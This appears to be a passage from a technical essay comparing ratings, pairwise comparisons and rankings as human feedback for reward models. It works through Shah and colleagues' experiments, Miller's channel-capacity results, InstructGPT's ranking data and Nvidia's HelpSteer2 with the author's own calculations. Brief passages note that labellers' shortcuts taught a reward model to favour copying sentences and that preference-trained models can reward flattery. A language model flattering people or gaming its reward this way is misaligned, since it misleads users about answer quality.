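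In the last two rows, "error" means the share of answers on which people disagreed with each other, because nobody can look up the true quality of a tagline or the true relevance of an image. If a shared true order existed and everyone erred independently, a disagreement rate of 29 per cent would correspond to an error rate of about 18 per cent (own calculation). But some of the disagreement may reflect differences in taste rather than error.

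Comparers did better on all seven tasks in the 2014 figures, but in the revised 2015 figures they did worse on taglines, and their lead on distances shrank from 29 percentage points to three. The passage that presents the new table gives no reason for the changes. The journal version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and colleagues, 2016), repeats the new numbers. In the new table, only the gaps for circles and sounds are large. If about fifty people per version judged eight pairs of distances each, a gap of three points would be about one standard error (own rough calculation), so chance could easily have produced it.

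Comparers finished sooner in every task, taking between 44 and 73 per cent of the scorers' time in the revised figures. But these times cover the whole task, and comparers probably had to give fewer answers. If each of the ten photographs appeared in exactly one pair, comparers gave five answers in 31 seconds, or 6.2 seconds each, and scorers gave ten in 70 seconds, or 7.0 seconds each (own calculation). In that case, comparing saves much more time per item than per answer.

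### The errors in bits

The formula 1 − h(p) for noisy comparisons converts these error rates into information about which item of a pair is larger. The table uses the revised error rates for the five tasks with true answers (own calculations).

| Task | Bits per pair, comparing | Bits per pair, scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Circles | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Ages | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Distances | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Spelling | 0.03 | 0.02 |
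| Sounds | 0.28 | 0.13 |

For circles and sounds, comparing gives about twice as much information about order as scoring does. For spelling, both methods give almost none, because people who are wrong four times in ten are close to guessing. For distances, the two methods give nearly the same amount, with scoring at 0.28 bits. The 46 per cent error rate reported for scoring in 2014 would have given only 0.005 bits, far less than comparing.

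The conversion slightly understates the information in the scores. It ignores the size of the gap between two scores, although a learner should trust a gap of forty years more than a gap of one. It also counts a tie as half an error, even though a tie at least shows that the scorer could not tell. Suppose a scorer ties on one pair in five and gets one in eight of the remaining pairs wrong. Her error rate under the paper's rule is 20 per cent, which gives 0.28 bits per pair, but a learner who sets the ties aside gains 0.37 bits per pair, averaged over all pairs (own calculation).

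The conversion also leaves out a score's information about size, as opposed to order, such as a scorer's estimate in miles of the distance between San Francisco and Austin.

### Why the scores do not contain the comparisons

The opening argument relies on comparisons being computable from scores. The comparisons that Shah and colleagues derived from the scorers' numbers meet this condition, so the data-processing inequality holds for them. But the comparers looked at two circles and picked the bigger one without first scoring each circle, even privately. Their answers and the scorers' numbers are separate sources, each with its own noise, so the inequality does not relate one to the other.

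Shah and colleagues draw this conclusion from the error rates. If people compared items by scoring each one and subtracting, direct comparisons would be unlikely to have fewer errors than comparisons converted from scores. They also suggest that scores might be noisier because evaluators have biases that may change over time, and because some inflate their scores while others score conservatively.

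Constant biases can't explain the errors in the table, because they don't change the order of one person's answers. Someone who adds ten years to every age still puts the photographs in the right order. The errors in the converted answers must come from something that varies between questions, such as a drifting sense of the scale or rounding to convenient numbers. Constant biases do cause errors when a learner pools scores from several people who saw different items.

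### When fewer errors give better estimates

An error rate per pair does not settle which method recovers the underlying quantities better, since a comparison with little noise still carries only one bit. Shah and colleagues therefore proved a theorem about the final estimates. They assume the Thurstone model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model in which the judge picks the item whose quality plus normally distributed noise is larger. There are d items, and the learner collects n answers, spread evenly over the items or over the pairs. The noise has standard deviation σc for a score and σo for a comparison, and every quality lies between −B and B. For the best possible method in the worst case, the average squared error per item is

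σc² × d/n for scores, and

between 0.0008 κ σo² × d/n and (5/κ²) σo² × d/n for comparisons,

where κ = Φ(2B/σo) × (1 − Φ(2B/σo)) and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The factor d/n is the same in both lines, so for either kind of answer, doubling the number of items doubles the answers needed for the same error, and doubling the number of answers halves the error. Once n is large enough for the theorem to apply, the better method therefore depends only on the noise levels and the spread of the qualities, not on how many answers are collected. Shah and colleagues recommend a small trial with known answers to measure the noise in each format before choosing.

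The 2015 follow-up states more exactly that comparisons are better if bu × σo² is less than σc², and scores are better if bl × σo² is greater than σc², where bu and bl depend only on σo and B. Between these two conditions lies a wide range where the theorem doesn't determine which is better. Even in the most favourable case, where the noise is much larger than the differences between items, the constants of the 2014 theorem guarantee that comparisons are better only if a score is about nine times as noisy as a comparison, and that scores are better only if a score has less than one seventieth of the noise of a comparison (own calculations). Lee and Courtade later improved the lower bounds in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, which narrows the range from one side.

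The threshold can be made more precise for many items of nearly equal quality. In that case, one comparison carries Fisher information 2/(πσo²) about the difference between two items, and evenly spread comparisons give an average squared error of about 0.79 σo² × d/n. Comparisons are then more accurate than the same number of scores if σo is below 1.13 σc (own calculation).

When a learner turns two scores into a comparison by subtracting one from the other, the difference contains the noise of both, with a standard deviation of √2 σc. Making fewer errors in direct comparisons than in converted scores therefore implies only that σo is below 1.41 σc. The 2015 paper inferred that σo was below σc, and the journal version replaced this with the weaker bound. When σo is between 1.13 and 1.41 times σc, people make fewer mistakes by comparing, yet the same number of scores gives better estimates.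 At the upper limit, where people behave exactly as if they compared two private scores, the opening argument would hold, and it takes 57 per cent more comparisons than scores to reach the same accuracy (own calculation).

Using the revised error rates, and assuming that the gaps between items follow a normal distribution, σo/σc is about 0.5 for circles, 0.8 for sounds, 1.0 for ages, 1.1 for spelling and 1.2 for distances (own rough calculations). Comparing is clearly ahead for circles and sounds, and the other three are near break-even. The threshold is too favorable to comparisons when items differ widely, as the circles do, because a learner who has only comparisons infers the size of a gap from how often judges get it wrong, and a judge who never errs reveals only the order.

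Shah and colleagues also compared estimates from pooled answers. They could do this for only three tasks, because taglines and relevance had no true answers, each circle question used a fresh random circle, and the pairs of photographs did not link all the photographs together. They drew five scorers and five comparers at random 100 times, estimated the quantities from each group, rescaled the estimates to run from −1 to 1, and measured the average squared error. Comparers did better on distances (0.168 against 0.330) and sounds (0.444 against 0.508), while scorers did slightly better on spelling (0.350 against 0.358). The test favours comparisons because the rescaling removes the units and the overall level, which scores supply and comparisons do not.

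They also measured Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, and it was higher for comparisons than for scores on all three tasks. For distances, tau was 0.547 for comparisons and 0.085 for scores, which means the pooled scores put about 46 per cent of pairs in the wrong order (own calculation). That matches the withdrawn error rate for scored distances and is hard to reconcile with the revised 20 per cent, yet the table of pooled results stayed the same in the later versions. A few wild guesses could have spoiled the averages of five people whose individual orders were mostly right. Either way, the distance task only weakly supports the large advantage for comparison that it seemed to show in 2014.

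The error from comparisons also depends on which pairs the judges see. The total squared error over all items grows like d²/n if the learner spreads the questions over all pairs or compares one reference item with each of the others. If the pairs form a chain, with each item compared only with the next, the total grows at least as fast as d³/n. In a further experiment with 140 people per task, the full set of pairs gave the smallest errors and the chain the largest. The follow-up extends the analysis to picks from m items and finds that m changes the error only by a constant factor, which agrees with Saha and Gopalan's result for finding the best item.

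Bias also separates the formats. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies raters whose bias distorts the scale but preserves the order of the items. In its example, an item of true value r on a scale from 0 to 1 gets an average rating of r². Items worth 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, and a little noise hides the difference. When the bias is extreme, a learner who treats such ratings as true values has a worse guarantee than one who uses comparisons. This provable advantage disappears when the comparisons have bias and noise of the same strength. The paper concludes that comparisons probably succeed in practice because people's comparisons are less biased and less noisy than their ratings, a claim that only experiments can check.

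### How many levels can a judge use?

Any advantage scores have comes from their many possible values, so it matters how many of those values a person can use consistently. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments that measured this in bits. In one, listeners had to identify which tone from a known set they had heard. They made no mistakes with two or three tones, and the information in their answers rose with the size of the set until it reached about 2.5 bits, equivalent to telling six tones apart perfectly. Adding more tones after that led to more mistakes but no more information.

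Other senses had similar limits: 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for the saltiness of a solution, and about 3.25 for the position of a pointer between two marks. The average across all the single dimensions Miller considered was 2.6 bits, or six to seven categories. In the pointer experiment, one group could answer with any number from 0 to 100 and another could use only the positions that occurred, but both conveyed the same amount of information. This suggests that people can't convey most of the 6.7 bits a 0 to 100 scale allows, and that a longer scale wouldn't help.

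People convey more information when they judge several dimensions than when they judge one. People who located a dot in a square conveyed 4.6 bits, and listeners who rated six separate properties of each tone conveyed 7.2. A developer who wants more information from each answer may gain more by asking about accuracy and politeness separately than by using a finer scale for overall quality. Each added dimension contributes less, however. Two pointer judgements would convey 6.5 bits if their information added up, compared with the 4.6 bits conveyed by locating the dot.

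Miller listed the seven-point rating scale with the seven seas and the seven deadly sins, and suspected that the recurrence of seven was a coincidence. His experiments also used simple stimuli with a correct answer, whereas the quality of a letter is complex and has no correct answer.

A calculation that uses no psychology gives a similar result. It assumes that a judge's impressions follow a normal distribution and that she places the boundaries between levels as well as possible. Rounding her impression to two levels, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, keeps 64 per cent of its reliability. Five levels keep 92 per cent, seven keep 96 and ten keep 98 (own calculations). If the unrounded impression has a reliability of 0.7, a five-level rating has a reliability of 0.64. An infinitely fine scale could add at most 0.06 to that, whereas a second judge using the same five levels would raise it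 to roughly 0.78.

Reliabilities near 0.7 are realistic for judgements in language-model evaluation. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three people rated the same 300 items. Each pair of raters agreed exactly on 46 to 53 per cent of items and within one point on 78 to 82 per cent, and their ratings correlated at 0.69 to 0.72. If the raters were equally noisy, that correlation is the reliability of one rating, and the formula for noisy ratings gives 0.85 to 0.92 bits per rating (own calculation). This is far below the ceiling of even a five-level scale, so disagreement between people limits the information in these ratings much more than the number of levels does.

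### Rating and comparing since 2025

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, ran the closest modern counterpart to the Mechanical Turk experiments, with professional translators as judges. Each translation went to the same three translators in all three formats. In the scoring format, a translator saw one translation at a time and marked each error with its type and severity, and a formula turned the marks into a score. In the comparing format, the translator saw two translations and said which was better or much better, or that they were about the same. In the third format, the translator marked errors with the two translations side by side.

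Like Shah and colleagues, they reduced all answers to an order (one better, a tie, or the other better). They then measured how much the translators agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Translation | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, no errors marked | Side by side, errors marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
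| English to German | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Simply comparing two translations worked barely better than scoring them. Only detailed scoring with both translations in view brought a large improvement, and only for German. Agreement was low throughout, partly because Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality. They suspect that raters who simply compared translations struggled because they had to weigh accuracy against style in their heads, whereas marking errors made the reasons for a judgment explicit. In both side-by-side formats, agreement was highest for the shortest passages.

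Seeing two translations together also made translators mark errors more consistently. When both translations of a Chinese sentence contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both 27 per cent of the time if they worked on one translation at a time, and 68 per cent of the time if they saw the two side by side. Part of the improvement carried over to translations that had not appeared together, for which the figure rose from 27 to 47 per cent. So at least some of the reliability of comparisons comes from seeing a second item, and ratings can benefit from that too. Plain comparison was still cheaper, costing about a third less than one-at-a-time scoring by the researchers' estimate, but it was worse at picking up subtle differences.

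Comparing does not always save time. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged how well captions described images, and comparing was not significantly faster than rating. A rating took about ten seconds, much of it spent reading the caption. The researchers expect comparisons to save more time on tasks that require more thought. With long AI answers, reading could again take up most of the time, because a judge has to read two answers for each comparison.

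*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetic quality, found that experts used the same 1 to 5 scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of ones and fives ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. If these scores were pooled without adjusting for the expert, they would partly reflect who rated each item. When the experts compared items instead, the order implied by each person's answers correlated with the group's at between 0.78 and 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. But some experts never declared a tie, while one did so in a quarter of cases, and experts who declared more ties agreed less with the group.

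AI developers increasingly use language models as judges, and they face the same choice between scoring and comparing. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tests both formats on 4,897 records that people had rated for arousal, dominance and valence, three standard dimensions of emotion. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash scored each record from 1 to 7, and a panel of five models, including these two, compared records in pairs. A scale built from the panel's comparisons put pairs of records in the same order as the human ratings more often than the direct scores did, by 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points overall and by 1.7 to 4.9 percentage points on pairs whose human ratings differed by a single point. The comparisons did better even though the target was a set of ratings, which might have been expected to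 favour direct scoring. Ties account for some of the gap, since a seven-level scale produces many of them and the evaluation gives half credit when a model scores two records the same.

Agreement among AI judges is a poor guide to how well either format matches human judgment. In *M-GATE*, three language models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.86, but with one human rater's at only 0.59 to 0.70. Language models that share a scoring habit will agree with one another, and a learner trained on their scores would learn the habit along with the information.

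## InstructGPT: rankings of four to nine answers

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI trained language models on human judgements collected first as ratings from 1 to 10, then as picks from sets of four, then as pairwise comparisons, and finally as rankings of four to nine answers. The rankings trained InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI has since replaced these models, but it published the size of the dataset, the loss function and the rate at which labellers agreed. With these details, we can trace how information from the rankings reached the reward model.

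### Picking the best of four

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained an earlier model, GPT-2, to continue book passages in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers from the company Scale AI saw a text with four samples. For Reddit posts they were told "Please read the text and select the best summary", and for the cheerful style "Choose the most positive and happy continuation". They picked one winner and did not rank the other three. The paper used four samples because a larger set lets a person "amortize the cost of reading and understanding the prompt" (the text to be continued or summarised).

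A pick from four can carry 2 bits. The 5,000 picks behind each of the main style models therefore held at most 10,000 bits, and the 60,000 behind each of the largest summarising models at most 120,000. Training used each pick whole, without splitting it into pairs. It maximised the average of

log( exp r(winner) / [exp r(1) + exp r(2) + exp r(3) + exp r(4)] )

where r is the reward model's score. This is the logarithm of the chance that the Plackett-Luce model gives to the observed pick.

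Ziegler and colleagues had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which they agreed could carry more information per label in the best case. They dropped them because it was hard to tell good labellers from bad ones. Two good labellers often put samples in a similar order but used the scale differently. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training, as labellers adjusted to the improving samples. In tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers.

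The picks were also noisy. Five per cent of the questions went to five labellers each, and two of the researchers labelled some of these too. Two labellers made the same pick 38 per cent of the time for cheerful continuations and 46 per cent for Reddit summaries, against 25 per cent by chance. The two researchers agreed with each other 62 per cent of the time for continuations and 61 per cent for summaries.

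Suppose that each set has one best sample, that a labeller picks it with probability q, and that errors fall evenly on the other three. Two labellers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)²/3, so the labellers' agreement rates imply a q of 0.56 for continuations and 0.65 for summaries. A labeller's pick carried about 0.32 bits for continuations and 0.50 for summaries, against almost 0.9 bits for a researcher's pick (own calculations). By this estimate, labellers' picks carried at most a quarter of the ceiling.

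### Counting 33,207 rankings

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors to judge InstructGPT's answers. A labeller first rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content, then ranked all the answers to the prompt. The researchers say they showed labellers four to nine answers per prompt to collect comparisons faster.

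The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts. The paper does not break them down by number of answers, so the table shows what the total information would be if every prompt had the same number (own calculations, from the earlier ceilings).

| Answers per prompt | Implied pairs per prompt | Ceiling per prompt, bits | Implied pairs in total | Ceiling in total, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 199,000 | 152,000 |
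| 6 | 15 | 9.5 | 498,000 | 315,000 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 1,195,000 | 613,000 |

Counting each implied pair as one bit overstates the most information a ranking can carry by 31 per cent for four answers and by 95 per cent for nine.

Labellers could also declare ties, and the interface encouraged them to do so when two answers seemed equally good. Ties raise the maximum information a ranking can carry, because four answers then allow 75 results (6.2 bits) instead of 24, and nine answers allow about 7.1 million (22.8 bits) (own calculations). But Ouyang and colleagues dropped tied pairs before training, so the reward model was not trained on this evidence that two scores should be close together. The loss function also did not use the ratings from 1 to 7, which could have shown whether a whole set of answers was good or bad.

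### Overfitting in a single pass

Ouyang and colleagues first split every ranking into pairs, shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and trained the reward model on it. The model overfitted in a single pass over the data, learning the particular examples at the expense of its accuracy on new ones. They attributed this to the strong correlation between pairs from the same ranking. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs. Shuffling puts those pairs in different batches, so training adjusts the model to the same text up to eight times in one pass. This is like training for several passes, which also made the model overfit.

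The remedy was to keep all pairs from one prompt together. The reward model scores each answer once, and a single update uses every pair. For a prompt x with K answers, the loss is

−1/(K(K − 1)/2) × Σ log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) )

where the sum runs over all pairs in the ranking and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as before. Nine answers need nine passes through the model this way, while scoring every pair separately would need 36 or more. With this change the model no longer overfitted, and Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy on held-out data, though without figures.

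The overfitting shows that the 36 pairs from one ranking are a poor substitute for 36 comparisons of different answers. It does not measure how far the number of pairs overstates the information in the ranking, because it also depends on the model's size and how fast it learns. A model with 6 billion parameters can memorise repeated text even if every label is correct and informative.

Dividing by the number of pairs gives every ranking the same total weight. That would be right if all the pairs in a ranking repeated the same evidence. If the pairs were independent, each should have the same weight, and a ranking of nine should count six times as much as a ranking of four. The right weighting is between these two. When the answers are nearly equal in quality, the estimates are most accurate if a pair from a ranking of nine gets half the weight of a pair from a ranking of four, but the averaged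 loss gives it one sixth (own calculation). Averaging therefore probably undervalued the longer rankings by a factor of about three.

Ouyang and colleagues kept the pairs together but still used rank-breaking. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of training simulated robots, rank-breaking "keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking". If four answers are equally good, the pairwise model assigns 62.5 per cent of its probability to cycles, which a labeller who sorts answers into ranks can't produce. For nine equally good answers, it assigns only about five millionths of its probability to all the possible rankings together (own calculations). Zhu and colleagues showed that the scores are still correct with enough data.

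### What 73 per cent agreement conveys

The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. If each of them matches a shared true answer with probability q, independently of the others, two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives 0.84, so one comparison in six is wrong and each carries about 0.36 bits. The agreement rate's margin of error of ±1.5 percentage points gives a range of 0.33 to 0.38 bits (own calculations).

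Comparisons with the same agreement rate can carry very different amounts of information, because errors may be spread unevenly across pairs. Suppose labellers always judge 45 per cent of pairs correctly and toss a coin on the other 55 per cent, where the answers are very close. They also agree 73 per cent of the time. A learner that can recognise the close pairs gains an average of 0.45 bits per comparison, while one that can't gains only 0.15 (own calculations).

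If four answers are evenly spaced in quality, each 2.8 times as strong as the next in the Plackett-Luce model, two labellers agree on 73 per cent of the pairs, as in the data. A ranking then conveys 1.45 bits about the order of the four answers, a pick conveys 0.66 bits, and a comparison of two answers chosen at random conveys 0.37 bits (own calculations, for a learner who knows the spacing but not the order). If all 33,207 rankings had been like this, the dataset would have conveyed about 48,000 bits, which is a third of its ceiling and about a quarter of a bit per implied pair. Longer rankings would have conveyed more.

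### Error or taste

These conversions treat every disagreement between labellers as a mistake by one of them. But one labeller may prefer a short answer and another a thorough one, and each may repeat their choice if asked again. Their choices then contain no label noise, and each carries a full bit of information about the labeller who made it.

The information in a label therefore depends on whose opinion the learner wants to know. Suppose a labeller, asked the same question twice, gives the same answer 90 per cent of the time. By the formula above, she reports her settled view correctly 95 per cent of the time, and her answer conveys 0.70 bits about that view. If she agrees with other labellers 73 per cent of the time, the same answer conveys only 0.36 bits about the shared view (own calculations; the 90 per cent is an assumption). Ouyang and colleagues report how often labellers agree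 with each other, but not how often one labeller repeats her own answer. To save money, they had a single labeller judge most comparisons, so the dataset can't be used to separate labellers' errors from differences in taste.

The InstructGPT team also divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the unseen group 69.6 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for the labellers they had learned from. If the groups had strongly different tastes, the drop should have been larger than three points. This is only weak evidence against individual differences, because each group of about eight people contains a mixture of tastes, and a reward model that had learned one average opinion would do about equally well on any such group.

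Screening the labellers also hides some differences. OpenAI preferred applicants who agreed with its researchers on about 75 per cent of comparisons, which excludes people with unusual tastes as well as careless ones. A second team, hired without a screening test, agreed with each other more often than the screened team, at 77.3 per cent. The paper doesn't explain why, but the unscreened labellers may have relied on simpler criteria that are easy to apply consistently.

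When labellers share a shortcut, the conversion errs in the opposite direction, because the shortcut raises agreement without adding information about quality. For example, in Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 study, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the post, and the researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If two labellers agree because both use this test, the formula counts their agreement as knowledge of which summary is best, and a reward model trained on their picks will learn to favour copying.

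The wording of the task can also change the answers. The instructions told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A labeller could rank the same answers differently under the two instructions without making any mistake. Ziegler and colleagues noted that honest judges disagree when every option has a different fault, and suggested asking people to describe the problems in a summary instead. This would raise agreement, because two people may accept that each has found a real problem even if they disagree about which is worst.

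### Does ranking save effort?

Neither OpenAI paper reports how long its labellers took, but text lengths allow a rough estimate. Prompts in the reward model's training set averaged 199 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If the answers were as long as those that labellers wrote themselves for customers' prompts, they averaged about 88 tokens. A labeller would then read 375 tokens to compare two answers and 551 to judge four. For the evenly spaced answers above, that gives the following amounts (own calculations).

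| Format | Bits conveyed | Bits per 1,000 tokens read | The same, if the prompt took no reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two | 0.37 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Pick from four | 0.66 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Ranking of four | 1.45 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

A pick is more efficient than a comparison only because it spreads the time spent reading the prompt over more answers, which is the reason Ziegler and colleagues gave. The ranking is the most efficient with or without that saving. But this estimate ignores thinking time, and sorting answers takes more of it than choosing a winner. A labeller may need up to five mental comparisons to rank four answers, and many more to rank nine. She may also need to reread answers she has forgotten.

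*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that ranking five answers is faster than labelling all ten pairs independently, which is plausible, but it gives no measurements. Using ten pairs as the baseline also favours ranking, since a learner that chooses its questions can sort five answers with at most seven comparisons if the judge makes no errors.

The time spent on recorded labels is only part of the labelling effort. In the 2019 work, labellers also answered quality-control questions, and Scale AI discarded the work of people who failed them. According to Ziegler and colleagues, this overhead can easily exceed the effort spent on the labels themselves in a short training run.

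*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the speed of a different kind of group judgement. Ten people who work with reinforcement learning trained a simulated hopping robot using two tools. One tool had them compare two video clips of the robot at a time. The other showed them a map of all the clips, and they put some of the clips into two groups and said which group was better. Each person gave feedback for 21 minutes with each tool, in varying order. The group tool produced 86.7 per cent more preferences in the same time, with a slightly lower error rate, measured against the known goal of the task (10.8 per cent against 12.8).

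If each preference were an independent comparison, this would be about twice as much information in the same time (own calculation). But the software draws these preferences from a person's judgement about two groups. When she says that a group of six clips is better than a group of four, the software records six pairs, although she has made only one decision besides choosing the groups' members. The researchers also tried recording every possible pair, which would be 24 in this example, and the robots often got stuck with poor behaviour. Like the shuffled pairs at OpenAI, the additional pairs repeated what the learner already had, and counting them as new made the results worse.

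The same paper also compares the methods in a simulation, with an artificial judge in place of people. When the judge compared groups that an algorithm had suggested, the resulting robots were significantly worse than those trained on the same number of pairwise preferences. They were better only when the judge could supply about three times as many preferences. When the judge chose the groups itself, the robots were somewhat better than those trained on the same number of pairwise preferences, but the difference was not statistically significant. The judge also used the true scores to find these groups, which a person could not do so precisely.

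The robots that the ten participants trained scored 61 per cent higher on average with the group tool, but with so few people Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. Several participants found the group tool harder to use, and one who made more comparisons with it called it "more cognitively demanding". The time saving seems unlikely to carry over to written answers, because a person can see at a glance that a robot has fallen over but has to read nine letters to a landlord before sorting them.

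### Pairs are still the default

Most published methods learn from pairs. Tang and Feng (2025) write in *Beyond Pairwise* that preference training for language models has mostly relied on choosing the better of two responses. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook still begins its account of reward models with Bradley-Terry training on pairs and treats losses for larger sets as variants. Lambert also notes that large technology companies often keep their newest research private, so published papers may not show what data those companies collect. Picks from larger sets, as in the 2019 work, seem to be rare in this literature.

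Whole rankings fit the same training methods with little extra mathematics. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) and *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) both start from the Plackett-Luce probability of a ranking. Taking logarithms gives the loss for answers in the order 1 to K:

−Σ ( r(i) − log[ exp r(i) + exp r(i + 1) + … + exp r(K) ] ), for i from 1 to K − 1

A ranking of nine thus contributes 8 terms instead of 36 pairs, and no term repeats another. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* also describes how to apply this formula without a separate reward model, by calculating the score from the language model's own probabilities. This approach is called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and its original form uses pairs.

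The loss for whole rankings, like the pairwise loss, depends only on differences between scores, as *Steered Not Stirred* points out. Rankings therefore don't teach a model an absolute scale of reward, which would make them equivalent to ratings, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* claims that they do.

Tang and Feng report that training on ranked data aligned language models with people's preferences better than the usual pairwise methods did. Their framework includes DPO as a special case and accepts picks from several options and rankings of only the top few places. They tested it with the Plackett-Luce model and with a Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the further it departs from a reference order. They attribute the gain to ranked data "combined with the right choice models", so the result doesn't show how much the additional information contributes by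 itself.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to whole rankings on a much smaller scale than OpenAI had. The reward is a weighted sum of features of each answer, based on a written rubric, and the released data contain 793 rankings for the fit. The model can learn from so few rankings because it has only the weights to estimate. The paper checked the resulting order of answers against several existing reward models but treated agreement only as reassurance, since models trained on preference data can also reward flattery.

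Training on whole rankings also makes the lower places matter more. At the start of training, when all scores are equal, the pairwise loss pushes the best of nine answers up as strongly as it pushes the worst down. The loss for whole rankings pushes the worst answer down about twice as strongly as it pushes the best up, because the worst answer lost eight successive picks (own calculation). This is appropriate if the labeller ordered every place with equal care, but survey researchers have often found that people rank their less preferred options less reliably. A developer who doubts the lower places can end the sum after the first two or three picks. For nine answers, the top three places allow 504 results, or 9 bits, about half the maximum for the full ranking.

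## HelpSteer2: ratings and preferences collected on the same answers

OpenAI's labellers rated and ranked the same answers, but its reward model learned only from the rankings. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset lets researchers train on either ratings or preferences and compare the results. Nvidia released it in June 2024 with about 10,000 requests to a language model, two answers to each, and people's ratings of both answers. A few months later it added the same annotators' preferences between the two answers. Earlier public datasets held one format or the other, on different requests, so a difference in results could come from either the texts or the format.

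In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators from Scale AI read each request and two answers to it. Each annotator first rated both answers on 5-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose one of six preferences, from −3 (the first answer is much better) through −2, −1, 1 and 2 to 3 (the second is much better), and wrote a reason. They could declare both answers invalid but could not declare a tie. Annotators who saw no other difference were instructed to prefer the shorter answer. For each pair, the researchers kept the three preferences closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number.

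Asking for a preference as well as ratings added little reading. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the average request had 713 characters and the average answer 1,493, so an annotator read a request and two answers, about 3,700 characters in total, before giving any judgement. Two helpfulness ratings can carry up to 4.6 bits, and a choice among six preferences up to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 more.

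### What each format records

The final preference and the difference between the two helpfulness ratings correlate at 0.90. Of the slight preferences, 58 per cent went with a difference of one point, and 93 per cent of the strongest preferences went with a difference of three or four. *When Less Is More* showed that grades such as "much better" only add noise if they don't follow the gap between the options. In HelpSteer2 they do follow the gap, at least as measured by the same people's ratings. An annotator who misread an answer would probably have made the same mistake in both formats, so the correlation overstates how well two independent measurements would agree.

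When two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their view that comparisons separate answers more finely than a 5-point scale. For example, the tenant may give two drafts a 3 and still prefer to send one of them.

Some of that 45.5 per cent is due to chance, however. Suppose the answers are equally good and each annotator picks −1 or 1 at random. Three annotators would all agree a quarter of the time. With five annotators, at least three would always agree, and because the researchers kept the three closest judgements, the result would always be a consistent preference. HelpSteer2's ratings came from an average of 3.41 annotators per answer. If that means a fifth of the pairs had five annotators and the rest had three, random choices alone would produce a consistent preference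 in 40 per cent of cases (own calculations). The true share due to chance is probably lower, because Nvidia added annotators mainly where the ratings differed widely. Annotators who followed the rule about shorter answers would also agree without seeing any difference in quality. The 45.5 per cent is therefore weak evidence of finer judgement, and the training results below are a better test.

Only the ratings record how good each answer is on its own, so a reward model trained on the helpfulness ratings gives scores mostly between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. A developer can set a threshold on these scores to discard poor answers from a large collection. The scores of Nvidia's best preference-trained model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on a benchmark and can be used only to compare answers to the same request.

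The ratings also split quality into five attributes, some of which overlap. Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so rating correctness adds little to rating helpfulness. Verbosity correlates with helpfulness at only 0.06. Wang and colleagues argue that a separate verbosity rating helps a reward model distinguish length from quality, which is harder to learn from a preference alone because longer answers tend to be better.

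### How far annotators agreed

Nvidia measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. In the quadratic-weighted version, disagreements count by the square of their size, so two answers two steps apart on the scale count four times as much as two answers one step apart:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two annotators on the same item) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

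A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The raw preferences had a kappa of 0.489. The helpfulness ratings were initially similar, at 0.465, but rose to 0.706 after Nvidia and Scale AI clarified the guidelines and removed annotators who often disagreed with others.

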